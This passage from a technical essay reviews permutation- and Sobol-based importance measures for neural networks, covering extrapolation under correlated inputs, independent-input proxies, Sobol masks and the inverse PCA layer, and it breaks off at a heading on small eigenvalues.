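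With independent inputs, all three models gave the correct ranking. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same weight, and often above x₉, whose weight is 20 per cent larger. The linear model still ranked every input correctly. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the method misleads only when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. They prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the average permutation importance of an input is proportional to its squared weight times its variance, as in the formula for τ′ above.

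*Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods* (Bladen and Cutler, 2024) confirms this with twelve inputs, four of which have pairwise correlations of 0.95. For a linear regression, permutation importance had a correlation of 1.000 with the true weights, compared with only about 0.7 for importance measured by refitting the model without the useful information in one input. So strong correlation between inputs does not by itself distort permutation importance when the model extrapolates correctly.

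Hooker and Mentch studied the problem in flexible models using two inputs with a correlation parameter of 0.9, where the output is x₁ plus noise and x₂ has no effect. They trained 100 forests on 200 points each. The data lie along the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points fill the whole square. Near the diagonal, the forests' predictions did not depend on x₂. In the empty corners they did, because a tree's prediction there is an average of training points from one neighbouring corner or the other, depending on how the tree split. Changing x₂ alone can therefore change the prediction, so x₂ is assigned importance even though it has no effect on the output.

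Neural networks failed differently in the same test. The predictions of 100 networks agreed near the data but varied much more away from it. This finding is more relevant to image classifiers because it implies that two networks with the same training data and similar accuracy can get different τ′ indices. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) produces such differences on purpose by altering a known model only where data are scarce, which substantially changes the Shapley values computed with unconditional draws.

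More data reduces the distortion but doesn't always remove it. In a variant of the main experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that their average rank from the bottom should be 4, and increased the sample from 100 to 5,000 points. With larger samples, the excess importance disappeared at low correlations but only shrank at high ones, where the average rank never fell below 5.

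They also used real data on hourly bicycle rentals. A random forest's standard permutation scores ranked temperature among the important inputs, but it looked quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows how important each input really is for bicycle rentals. Retraining also lowers the score of any input whose information the others can supply, even if the original forest made no extrapolation errors.

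### A repeat of the experiment, and a reply

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input experiment and got a different result for neural networks. The random forests again gave x₁ and x₂ too much importance, but the networks, like the linear models, gave values close to those for independent inputs. The networks explained about 99 per cent of the output variance on new data. The two teams used different software, so how badly a network extrapolates may well depend on how it is fitted. It is therefore hard to predict from either experiment what a large image classifier would do.

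Their other example shows how large the errors can get. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, 506 records of house values in thousands of dollars, where it predicted better than their neural network and random forest. The interaction terms multiply inputs together, and the products can become huge for combinations that never occur. The permutation importance of ZN, which records how much land is zoned for large plots, was about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. When the new values of ZN had to fit the other inputs, the importance fell to 0.72. Shapley values were also distorted, because the calculation for a house worth 8.8 relied on predictions as low as −1,000.

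Emanuele Borgonovo also co-wrote the inverse PCA paper, which uses unrestricted swaps on pixels. The newer paper calls importance measures based on unrestricted permutations flawed because of extrapolation, and recommends drawing new values that fit the other inputs.

The ten-input experiment shows a drawback of that advice. Borgonovo and colleagues take 2τ² as the correct importance. For x₁ and x₂, this value falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation parameter rises from 0 to 0.9, even though their weights stay at 1. By this standard, at 0.9, unrestricted shuffling would give even a perfect copy of the true formula a score five times too high, with no extrapolation error. A lower score after conditional redrawing is therefore not by itself evidence of such an error, and the predictions of −1,000 are much better evidence.

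Zhu and Apley make this objection in a reply to Hooker, Mentch and Zhou. They accept that extrapolation makes unrestricted scores unreliable, but think it is just as serious a problem that conditional redrawing underrates correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect and suggest a correction, which is exact only for linear models. Zhu and Apley prefer a method that makes small changes to an input near the actual data. In their tests, its rankings agreed closely with those from unrestricted shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and were more accurate than those from shuffling when the model did not.

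For a trained image classifier, the two errors are hard to separate because there is no true formula to compare with. The large drop from unrestricted to conditional scores could come from either error.

 

### Heatmaps of τ′ for three image classifiers

Hahn and colleagues used unrestricted swaps to draw heatmaps of pixel importance, working directly on the pixels without the inverse PCA layer. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so a network receives 3,072 inputs.

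The experiment compared three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. LeNet-5 is a small, early design with two convolutional layers. ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 each have over a hundred layers, with connections that skip some of them. The output studied was the training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class. A pixel therefore gets a high τ′ if swapping it changes the loss a lot, in either direction.

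The indices are calculated from 20,000 finite changes, which are the differences between the output before and after a swap. This is presumably the number per input, since 20,000 in total would leave only six or seven for each. Hahn and colleagues drew one heatmap per colour channel and another that averages the three.

In all three networks, importance was low near the borders and higher towards the centre, with a similar pattern in every colour channel. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, which usually show the object in the middle. The margin of near-zero importance was considerably wider for LeNet than for the other two networks. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have a more complex decision process that uses more of the image.

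The heatmaps do support the narrow claim that changing one border pixel on its own barely affects the loss. The contrast between centre and border is also less vulnerable to the problem seen in the ten-input experiment, where two inputs were correlated and eight were independent. In an image, every pixel has correlated neighbours, and the correlation hardly depends on position, so any inflation of the estimates may be fairly even.

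A network may still rely on the border when it is dark in the heatmap. Suppose a network's output were the average of 100 border pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with every other. Each pixel would have a τ′ of 0.0001, and the sum over all 100 would be about 1 per cent of the output variance. The border would look almost irrelevant, although it completely determines the output. Each pixel in the two-pixel edge detector has a τ′ of 1, ten thousand times as much, although that output varies far less. Heatmaps of single-pixel swaps therefore give higher values to fine detail than to broad areas such as sky or grass, even though these areas may well help a classifier to recognise an aeroplane or a horse.

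LeNet's wider margin could also come from how its filters cover the image, regardless of how complex its decisions are. LeNet-5 normally uses filters of 5 by 5 pixels without padding, so the first layer's filters cover a corner pixel in only one position but a central pixel in 25. Drawing the same heatmap for an untrained LeNet would help distinguish the two explanations. Some of the pattern might also change from one training run to the next, as the disagreement among Hooker and Mentch's networks suggests, and retraining each network several times would show how much.

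## Can the analysis simply use independent inputs instead?

The functional ANOVA requires the inputs in the analyst's sample to be independent, but that sample does not have to resemble the network's training data. An analyst can therefore generate independent inputs and run the network on those instead of real images. All the results for independent inputs then hold, so the two-pixel edge detector has a mean dimension of 1 instead of 20.

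The drawback of independent inputs is that the output variance no longer comes from real images. The earlier function 11x₁ − 10x₂ has a variance of 1 when x₂ is a copy of x₁, but 121 + 100 = 221 when the two are independent. x₁ then accounts for 55 per cent of the variance and x₂ for 45 per cent. The two indices are the same as the τ′ indices from swaps, and only the variance they are divided by has changed. The shares are correct for the function, but almost all the variation they explain is absent from the data. How much this matters for a real network depends on the choice of independent inputs. Researchers have tried noise images, random masks and camera settings.

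### Noise images for a digit classifier

*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) analyses a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 greyscale 28 by 28 pixel images. The network has a convolutional layer with 28 small filters, a layer of 128 neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. It classified 98.5 per cent of 10,000 held-out images correctly.

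Hoyt and Owen used 13 distributions, all with independent pixels. In one, each pixel is black or white with equal probability, and in another it can take any shade of grey. For the other eleven, they drew each pixel separately from the values it takes in real images, using either all the digits or only one digit. An image made from sevens has realistic brightness at every position, but neighbouring pixels usually come from different sevens, so it looks like a speckled cloud instead of a pen stroke. Hoyt and Owen considered the single-digit distributions the most relevant, but added that "ways to get around the independence assumption would be valuable".

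Independence also allows more efficient sampling. Hahn and colleagues change each pixel separately, always starting from the same image, so one unusual image can affect all 784 indices. Hoyt and Owen used winding stairs, which keeps each change and moves on to the next pixel until the whole image is new. With independent pixels, every intermediate image is a proper draw from the chosen distribution. In all their comparisons, winding stairs gave less noisy estimates than the single-start method. They ran a million such sequences for each single-digit distribution, which took 785 million network runs per distribution, and twice as many for the other three.

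The network's last step, the softmax, turns ten scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Hoyt and Owen estimated mean dimensions both before and after this step. These are some of their results for two of the ten outputs:

| Source of pixel values | Digit 0, before softmax | Digit 0, after softmax | Digit 1, before softmax | Digit 1, after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
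| Black or white | 1.66 | 11.07 | 1.76 | 936.04 |
| Uniform grey | 1.65 | 6.92 | 1.62 | 4,108.99 |
| All digits | 1.79 | 8.77 | 1.77 | 4.68 |
| Zeros only | 1.92 | 3.52 | 1.65 | 6.81 |
| Ones only | 1.48 | 36.12 | 1.56 | 2.88 |

Before the softmax, all 130 estimates lie between 1.35 and 1.92. The bound in Owen's slides then limits interactions of 100 or more pixels to 0.92/99 of the variance, or about 0.9 per cent. On these inputs, the scores are mostly sums of contributions from single pixels and very small groups.

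After the softmax, the estimates range from 2.83 to 36.12, except for the digit 1 output, which got 936 and 4,109 on the two kinds of pure noise. Those two values are impossible because a function of 784 inputs cannot have a mean dimension above 784. Hoyt and Owen attribute them to dividing by a tiny output variance, which magnifies small sampling errors. Presumably the network gave the digit 1 a noticeable probability on very few of the noise images, and both the numerator and denominator depended on those few.

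The other estimates also rise after the softmax, because exponentiating turns a sum into a product. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 independent normal contributions of equal size, with a total variance of 10. The score has a mean dimension of 1, but its exponential has a mean dimension of about 9.9, by a formula for products that Hoyt and Owen quote. This is only a rough guide, because the softmax also divides by a sum of exponentials. Still, an analyst who studies probabilities instead of scores could find strong interactions in a network that only adds up contributions from single pixels.

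Hoyt and Owen's maps of the indices show the same effect. When pixel values come from images of 0s, the map of total indices for the probability of a 0 has a bright spot just left of the centre. The first-order indices lack this spot, so it reflects interactions, and it is weaker before the softmax. The same region is bright for 2 and 8, so it probably helps to separate them from 0. Such maps are readable because MNIST digits are centred and scaled to the same size, so a given pixel has a similar meaning in every image. Hoyt and Owen think analysts may need a different way to trace predictions back to inputs when images are less carefully aligned.

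Hoyt and Owen found similar, low mean dimensions before the softmax under 13 input distributions, which they consider reassuring. The agreement shows that the result hardly depends on how bright each pixel tends to be. But all 13 distributions leave out the correlations between pixels, so the agreement reveals little about how the network processes real pen strokes. Images with independent pixels look like speckled noise, far from the digits the network was trained on. Hooker and Mentch's neural networks agreed near their training data but differed away from it, so some of what Hoyt and Owen measured may be specific to one training run.

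### Random binary inputs

Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, do not try to imitate real pixels at all. They set every input to −1 or 1 with equal probability and call the result the Boolean mean dimension. (Christoph Feinauer also co-wrote the inverse PCA paper.)

Binary inputs make the functional ANOVA very simple. Any function of inputs s₁, …, s_d that are each −1 or 1 is a weighted sum of products:

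f = c + Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + …

The products are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the variance component of a set of inputs is the square of its weight. Writing wᵤ for the weight of the set u, the Boolean mean dimension is

Σ |u|·wᵤ² / Σ wᵤ²,

where both sums run over all non-empty sets. For s₁ + s₁s₂ this gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, the same as for the earlier example with normal inputs. As before, the total indices are enough. Flipping an input from −1 to 1 changes the output by some amount, and the total index is the average of the square of half that change. The calculation needs only the network and random numbers, without a single image from the dataset.

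Demyanenko and colleagues chose independent inputs because the distribution of real images is unknown. They criticise the swaps of Hahn and colleagues for neglecting correlations within an image, and say that a new pixel value should be drawn from its distribution given the other pixels. They are right about swaps, but conditional redrawing would still give the sum of two correlated pixels a mean dimension below 1. Their derivation also wrongly assumes that the terms of the decomposition stay orthogonal when inputs are dependent. Random binary inputs avoid this problem but also lack the correlations of real images, so Demyanenko and colleagues present the Boolean mean dimension only as a proxy for a network's sensitivity.

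Demyanenko and colleagues used the proxy to study double descent. As networks get larger, their error on new data often rises to a peak near the size at which they can first fit all their training data, then falls again. The Boolean mean dimension peaked at nearly the same size. They derived this mathematically for the random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, when it learns to imitate a linear classifier. They also found the peak in experiments with random feature models and two-layer networks on MNIST and with versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In several experiments they gave 10 to 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels, which makes both peaks easier to see. With correct labels, the random feature model on MNIST still had an easily identified peak in the Boolean mean dimension, although the peak in its error on new data was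 less pronounced.

Some evidence also suggests that the measure is relevant to real images. Demyanenko and colleagues took test images that a two-layer network classified correctly and flipped the signs of random pixels until the network made a mistake. The networks with the highest Boolean mean dimension needed the fewest flips. Training a network on random labels before the correct ones raised both its test error and its Boolean mean dimension.

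A low Boolean mean dimension does not always indicate a better network. With the optimal penalty on large weights, the random feature model's test error fell steadily as the model grew, but its Boolean mean dimension still peaked. For very large training sets, the theory predicts another peak where the number of features equals the number of inputs, although the test error has no peak there.

Demyanenko and colleagues tested whether the location of the peak depended on the binary inputs, because if it did, we could learn little about the network from it. They repeated the measurement with normal inputs, with uniform inputs between −1 and 1, and with real training images in which they replaced one pixel at a time with a uniform random value. They averaged over 20 runs of two-layer networks trained on MNIST with 20 per cent wrong labels. The peak appeared at the same network size for all four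 kinds of input. The curves for binary and normal inputs were identical, as the theory for the random feature model predicts for independent inputs with equal means and variances.

This test compares only where the mean dimension peaks, not how large it is, because Demyanenko and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1. In another experiment, changing the range of the training pixels changed the values but not the pattern. The version with real images also redraws each pixel independently of its neighbours, as a swap does. The results support using the Boolean mean dimension to compare networks of different sizes, but a value of 2 for one network, for example, does not mean that its pixels typically interact in pairs on real images.

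### Random masks on one image

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, start from a real image and randomly hide parts of it. They divide the image into 11 by 11 cells and give each cell a random mask value M between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every pixel x in the cell becomes

M·x + (1 − M)·μ,

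where μ is a fixed baseline, such as black. At M = 1 the pixel is unchanged, at M = 0 it is black, and in between it is dimmed. Blurring the cell by a varying amount is an alternative. The inputs of the analysis are the 121 mask values, which are independent no matter how strongly the pixels are correlated.

The procedure draws two sets of N masks, A and B, from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence. For each cell, it takes the masks in A, replaces that cell's values with those from B, and runs the network on the newly masked images. Jansen's estimator turns the changes in output into the cell's total index. Computing the total and first-order indices for d cells takes N(d + 2) runs. With N = 32 and d = 121, one image takes 3,936 runs.

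Fel and colleagues compared the method mainly with RISE, which also needs only the network's outputs. RISE hides random cells completely and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes, scores a region by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. One test, deletion, greys out pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the class score falls, so lower numbers are better. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50V2 network, total indices scored 0.121, RISE 0.127 and a random order 0.235. First-order indices scored 0.170, so including interactions between cells helped.

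The method also beat RISE on the three other networks in this test. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's gradients, scored 0.123 on ResNet50V2 but did better than total indices on the other three. A second test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. With a ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, total indices succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time, RISE 86.4 per cent, and always choosing the centre 69.6 per cent. An explanation took about 6 seconds, half as long as with RISE.

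Neither test shows whether the heatmaps are right. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant, much as the masks do, so a method may score well by finding the cells where this kind of damage disrupts the network most. The pointing game measures agreement with people, and Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a network may not rely on the same regions as a person.

The method also differs from an analysis over a dataset because all the variance comes from masking one image. The indices therefore describe how the network responds when parts of that image fade. The sum of the 121 total indices, each divided by the variance, would be a valid mean dimension, but only for the network's response to masks on that image.

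A cell can matter to the classification and still have an index of zero. If the baseline and the cell are both black, masking the cell changes nothing. The empty middle of a handwritten 0 would therefore get no credit for distinguishing the digit from an 8, although drawing a stroke there could well change the classification. With a different baseline, the middle could get credit, but any region that matches the new baseline would get none.

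The distribution of the masks also matters. In an experiment with film reviews, Fel and colleagues removed each word with a probability of one half and used the total indices to explain the predictions of BERT, a language model. In a word-deletion test, where lower is better, the indices scored 0.662, compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time. A variant, also described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), gives each index a plus or minus sign according to whether hiding that part of the input alone lowers or raises the model's score. It scored 0.598 on the test. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words at a time, the test score improved to 0.527, about as good as removing single words. The original masks had often deleted so many important words that little of the review's meaning was left.

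Masked photographs can be just as unlike the training data. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, point out that a change in output may then come from the unfamiliar image instead of the loss of an important feature. They create a second version of a fake face, with changes too small to see, that the detector classifies as real. They then replace the masked parts of the original with the same parts of this version, instead of blurring them. The mask values are still independent, but every masked image looks almost the same as the original.

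To test the explanations, Tsigos and colleagues altered the three highest-scoring segments of each image and measured how often the detector still recognised it as a fake. A lower accuracy implies that the explanation found more important segments. They used 1,270 images for each of four kinds of fake:

| Kind of fake | Accuracy with blurring masks | Accuracy with the new masks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 0.490 | 0.383 |
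| Face2Face | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| FaceSwap | 0.574 | 0.506 |
| NeuralTextures | 0.313 | 0.152 |

The new masks gave better explanations for three of the four kinds. However, the test alters the segments with the same type of attack that produced the second version of each face. Tsigos and colleagues reply that one attack covers the whole image and the other only the chosen segments, but explanations based on such attacks could still have an advantage. An analyst can also apply masks to an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels.

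### Lighting, angle and other image settings

An analyst can also vary the conditions under which a camera might have taken an image, instead of hiding parts of it. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, did this for a ResNet18 that detects weld defects. They created 1,000 versions of one image with independent random changes in brightness, rotation and tilt. They then approximated the network's output by a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the chosen distribution. The squared coefficients give the Sobol indices directly, as the squared weights do for binary inputs.

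Tilt alone accounted for 37 per cent of the variance, brightness for 17 per cent and rotation for 11 per cent. The remaining 35 per cent came from interactions, the largest of which was between brightness and tilt, at 16 per cent. These figures imply a mean dimension of about 1.41. With only three inputs, an analyst can estimate every component and easily explain it to a factory engineer, which is hardly possible with 784 pixels.

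Bahr and colleagues also tested a classifier that BMW uses to check the emblems on its cars. They took 100 photographs with a real camera, varying the lighting and the angle of the emblem. Rotation accounted for 37 per cent of the variance, brightness for 23 per cent and their interaction for 40 per cent. The inputs are independent and every image is a real photograph, so the experiment avoids the problems of correlated inputs and impossible images. But the shares depend on the chosen ranges. The brightness range started at 0 lux, or complete darkness, and a narrower range would probably have given brightness a smaller share. The analysis also cannot show which parts of the emblem the classifier uses.

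Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, apply the idea to a whole dataset and to neurons inside the network. They studied AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs, with changes such as erasing a rectangle, blurring, rotating and shifting colours. The class of the photograph and the order of the changes were also independent inputs, so the variance includes both differences between photographs and the effects of altering them. The class's first-order index rose in deeper layers, as one would expect in a classifier. All three networks were highly sensitive to the removal of colour.

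Applying every change to every photograph can leave little of the original, so Kharyuk and colleagues added random switches that turn each change on or off. The switches made the inputs dependent. For example, the rotation angle has to be zero when rotation is off. They considered Sobol indices unreliable for dependent inputs and used Shapley effects instead, which divide the variance among such inputs. A simpler solution would have been to treat each switch and its settings as a single input, which the functional ANOVA allows because an input can consist of several numbers. These combined inputs are independent, since each switch affects only the settings of its own change.

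## How does an inverse PCA layer work?

Made-up independent inputs satisfy the theory's independence assumption but lack the correlations in real images. The inverse PCA layer makes it possible to use real images by describing them with different numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph is normally a list of 3,072 pixel values, but it can also be described by the amounts of 3,072 fixed patterns that add up to the photograph. PCA finds patterns whose amounts are uncorrelated across the dataset. The layer converts these amounts back into pixels, so a network trained on pixels can still process them.

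### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns. Let x be an image, written as a column of d pixel values. The first step is to standardise it. From each pixel, subtract that pixel's mean over the dataset, and divide the result by its standard deviation. If m is the column of means and s the column of standard deviations, the standardised image is

u = (x − m)/s,

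where the division works pixel by pixel.

The covariance matrix C of the standardised images is a d by d table whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of pixels i and j. Every standardised pixel has a variance of 1, so C is also the correlation matrix. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of atomic charges, points out that standardising stops the results of PCA from depending on the scale of each variable. For images, this means that a pixel with little contrast counts as much as any other.

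An eigenvector of C is a column w that changes only in length when C multiplies it, so that Cw = λw. The number λ is its eigenvalue. Because C is symmetric, it has d eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Let W be the matrix with these eigenvectors as its columns, and Λ the matrix with the eigenvalues on its diagonal, largest first, and zeros elsewhere. Then CW = WΛ, and WᵀW is the identity matrix. The principal components of an image are the entries of

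z = Wᵀu = Wᵀ((x − m)/s).

Their means are zero, and two lines show that they are uncorrelated:

E[zzᵀ] = Wᵀ E[uuᵀ] W = WᵀCW

= WᵀWΛ = Λ.

The entries of E[zzᵀ] off the diagonal are the covariances between different components, and they are all zero. Those on the diagonal show that the variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Sihag, Cavallo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Covariance Matrices*, describe PCA as a change of basis, which loses no information as long as the analyst keeps all d components. (They use "principal components" for the eigenvectors, as many people do. Here the term means the coordinates z.)

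For the two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95, the components are

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

with variances of 1.95 and 0.05. The first measures the overall brightness of the pair and the second its contrast. Larger images are similar. The components with the largest variances mostly describe broad areas of light and dark, and those with the smallest describe fine detail.

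### Adding the layer to a trained network

WWᵀ is the identity matrix as well, so reversing the calculation is easy:

x = m + s(Wz),

where s again works pixel by pixel. This is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, which is what an ordinary linear layer computes. Placing it in front of the trained network g gives the extended network

h(z) = g(m + s(Wz)).

If z contains the components of a real image x, then h(z) = g(x). The extended network makes the same predictions as before, but its inputs are uncorrelated.

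Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, his PhD thesis, prints the code that he and his coauthors used. The whole method has seven steps:

1. Train the network on ordinary images and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Compute m, s and W from a set of images.
3. Convert each image into its principal components, keeping all of them.
4. Put the inverse map in front of the network, and check that the outputs match the original ones up to rounding error.
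5. Take two images and replace one component of the first with the same component of the second.
6. Map the result back to pixels, run the network and record how much the output changed. Do this for every component.
7. Repeat with many pairs of images. For each component, take half the average squared change. Add these up over all components and divide by the variance of the output.

The last three steps are the swaps described earlier, applied to components instead of pixels. The output is again the training loss, one number per image. Dividing each component by its standard deviation beforehand would not change the result, because each swap would still produce the same image.

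The code stores each image as a row and the eigenvectors as the rows of a matrix. To convert back to pixels, it undoes the rotation, multiplies by the standard deviations, and then adds the means. It undoes the rotation with a general matrix inversion, which it repeats for every pair of images. Using the transpose would give the same result, because the matrix is orthogonal.

The code differs from step 7 in that it takes the variance of the changes instead of their average square, so it first subtracts the average change. The two versions agree when the components are independent, because the average change is then zero. With dependent components, the average change can differ from zero, for instance if swapped images look odd and usually have a higher loss, and the code then gives a lower value than the formula in Hahn and colleagues' preprint. The thesis and the preprint report identical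 mean dimensions for their three main networks, so both sets of figures presumably come from the same version of the calculation.

The general idea is older than the thesis, which presents the layer as new. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, had already put an inverse transformation in front of a trained model, with PCA as his main example. His model was a random forest that used 46 terrain and satellite-image features to detect rock glaciers, which are slopes of creeping, ice-rich debris. Forty of the features measured texture, and many were nearly duplicates. Brenning shuffled the principal components of these forty instead of the features themselves, but he did not estimate a mean dimension.

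### Why not retrain on principal components?

An analyst could also convert the images to principal components and train a new network on those. Hahn and colleagues decided against this because it would produce a different network and might distort the results.

For convolutional networks, the difference would probably be large. Their filters combine neighbouring pixels, but principal components have no comparable neighbours because they are ordered only by eigenvalue. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, tested a milder change by rearranging the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same random order, which loses no information, and training networks on the result. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 57.3 per cent. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron receives every pixel, reached 59.3 per cent with either order.

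Fully connected networks can tolerate more than a new order of pixels. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, studied networks with a fully connected first layer whose random starting weights favour no direction. They proved that, under gradient descent, such a network's predictions depend on the images only through the inner products between them, along with the training labels. (The inner product of two images multiplies them pixel by pixel and adds up the results.) Rotating all the images leaves every inner product unchanged:

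(Wᵀu)ᵀ(Wᵀv) = uᵀWWᵀv = uᵀv.

Retraining such a network on the components of standardised images should therefore give much the same network as training it on the standardised images, apart from differences caused by the random starting weights. This no longer holds if the analyst also whitens the components, rescaling each to a variance of 1. Wadia and colleagues found that whitening can reduce or even prevent generalisation to new images. Their theorem does not cover the networks in the inverse PCA paper, which are convolutional and which Hahn and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

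There are also practical reasons not to retrain the model on principal components. Brenning notes that analysts often receive a finished model and cannot change its inputs. Even when they can, he would rather choose inputs for accuracy than for ease of explanation. In his study, accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.801 with the original features to 0.791 with principal components, but he reports that the loss can be larger.

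The inverse PCA layer's weights come from data, since m, s and W summarise a set of images, but computing them requires no labels and training never adjusts them. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the eigenvectors as the starting weights of a network's first layer, keeps that layer frozen for some epochs, and then trains it with all the others. That layer converts pixels into components, usually only the leading ones, and once training has changed its weights, its outputs are no longer principal components. The paper's main aim is to build a new network that is easier to explain than one trained on principal components. Explaining an existing network requires the inverse PCA layer's weights to stay fixed, because any change to them would alter the predictions.

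### What it costs

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so each pair of images requires 3,072 runs of the network, plus one for the unchanged first image. The code in Hahn's thesis pairs each of the 10,000 test images with the next one. That makes 9,999 pairs and about 31 million runs.

For each pair, the code runs the network on 6,146 images but uses only 3,073 of the results. The unused images are the second image of the pair and 3,072 images that take all components but one from it. With one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card, an estimate took 29 minutes for LeNet-5, 2 hours 55 minutes for ResNet-101 and 6 hours 49 minutes for DenseNet-121. Leaving out the unused images would probably save close to half of that time. Making an estimate at every tenth epoch of ResNet-101's 120-epoch training took 35 hours.

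PCA adds little computation at this size, since W has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries and the analyst computes it only once. But the computation needed to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixels, as Sihag and colleagues note. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. Its W would have about 22.7 billion entries and take up about 91 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry, and every pair of images would need 49 times as many network runs as in CIFAR-10. At that size, the analyst would have to shrink the images or swap components in groups.

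### The two-pixel example in principal components

Single-pixel swaps gave the edge detector x₁ − x₂ an estimated mean dimension of 20. In principal components, the same function is

x₁ − x₂ = √2 z₂,

which depends on a single input. Swapping z₁ does not change the output at all. Swapping z₂ changes it by √2(z₂′ − z₂), which has a mean square of 2 · 2 · 0.05 = 0.2. Half of that is 0.1, exactly the variance of the output, so the mean dimension is 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ equals √2 z₁, and its mean dimension is also 1.

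The same is true of any linear function of any number of pixels. Such a function is linear in the components, and by the earlier formula, the estimate from swaps is exactly 1 for any linear function of uncorrelated inputs. This does not require the components to be independent, so it holds for real photographs too. The result can also be used to test the code, because the first layer of a convolutional network is linear before its activation function. Hahn's estimates for that layer in two versions of LeNet-5 were 0.9991 and 0.9992.

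For nonlinear functions, a change of coordinates can remove interactions or create them. The product of the two pixels is

x₁x₂ = (z₁² − z₂²)/2,

a sum of one function of z₁ and another of z₂. Its mean dimension in components is 1, although in pixels it consists entirely of an interaction. The reverse happens to (x₁² − x₂²)/2, which treats the pixels separately but equals z₁z₂. The mean dimension of the extended network therefore counts interactions between components, and the thesis says plainly that it is not the mean dimension for the original pixels.

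### Why swaps are exact for Gaussian data

Suppose that the images follow a multivariate normal distribution, also called Gaussian. The components are linear functions of the pixels, so they are jointly normal too, with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. If all the eigenvalues are positive, their joint density is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ zᵢ²/λᵢ) = exp(−z₁²/2λ₁) · … · exp(−z_d²/2λ_d).

The density is a product of one factor per component, so the components are independent. A component with an eigenvalue of zero never varies, so it is also independent of the others. Brenning also notes that the components of normally distributed data are independent.

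We now replace zᵢ with zᵢ′ from another randomly chosen image. The new value has the same distribution as the old one and is also independent of the remaining components, so the swapped list has the same joint distribution as z. Mapping it back to pixels with the same formula as before gives an image with the same distribution as x, so the network never processes an image unlike its training data. The τ′ indices then equal the total indices, and their sum divided by the variance is the exact mean dimension.

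The two pixels illustrate this. Take a starting image with values of 1.0 and 1.1, and a donor with −0.9 and −0.6:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Donor image | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| After swapping pixel 1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| After swapping z₁ | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| After swapping z₂ | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The difference between the pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The pixel swap creates a difference more than six times as large, which would practically never occur in the data. Swapping z₁ darkens both pixels, and swapping z₂ slightly increases the contrast between them. Both results could easily occur in the data.

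Photographs do not follow a normal distribution. Random images drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariances as photographs look like blurry clouds, without objects or sharp outlines. But part of the result holds for any distribution. The new value zᵢ′ has variance λᵢ and is uncorrelated with the other components, since it comes from a different image. The swapped images therefore have the same means and covariances as the real ones, so neighbouring pixels stay as strongly correlated as before. However, uncorrelated components can still depend on one another, and a swap breaks that dependence. A swap can also produce impossible pixel values, such as a pixel darker than black, and the code in Hahn's thesis does not correct them.

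### Small eigenvalues

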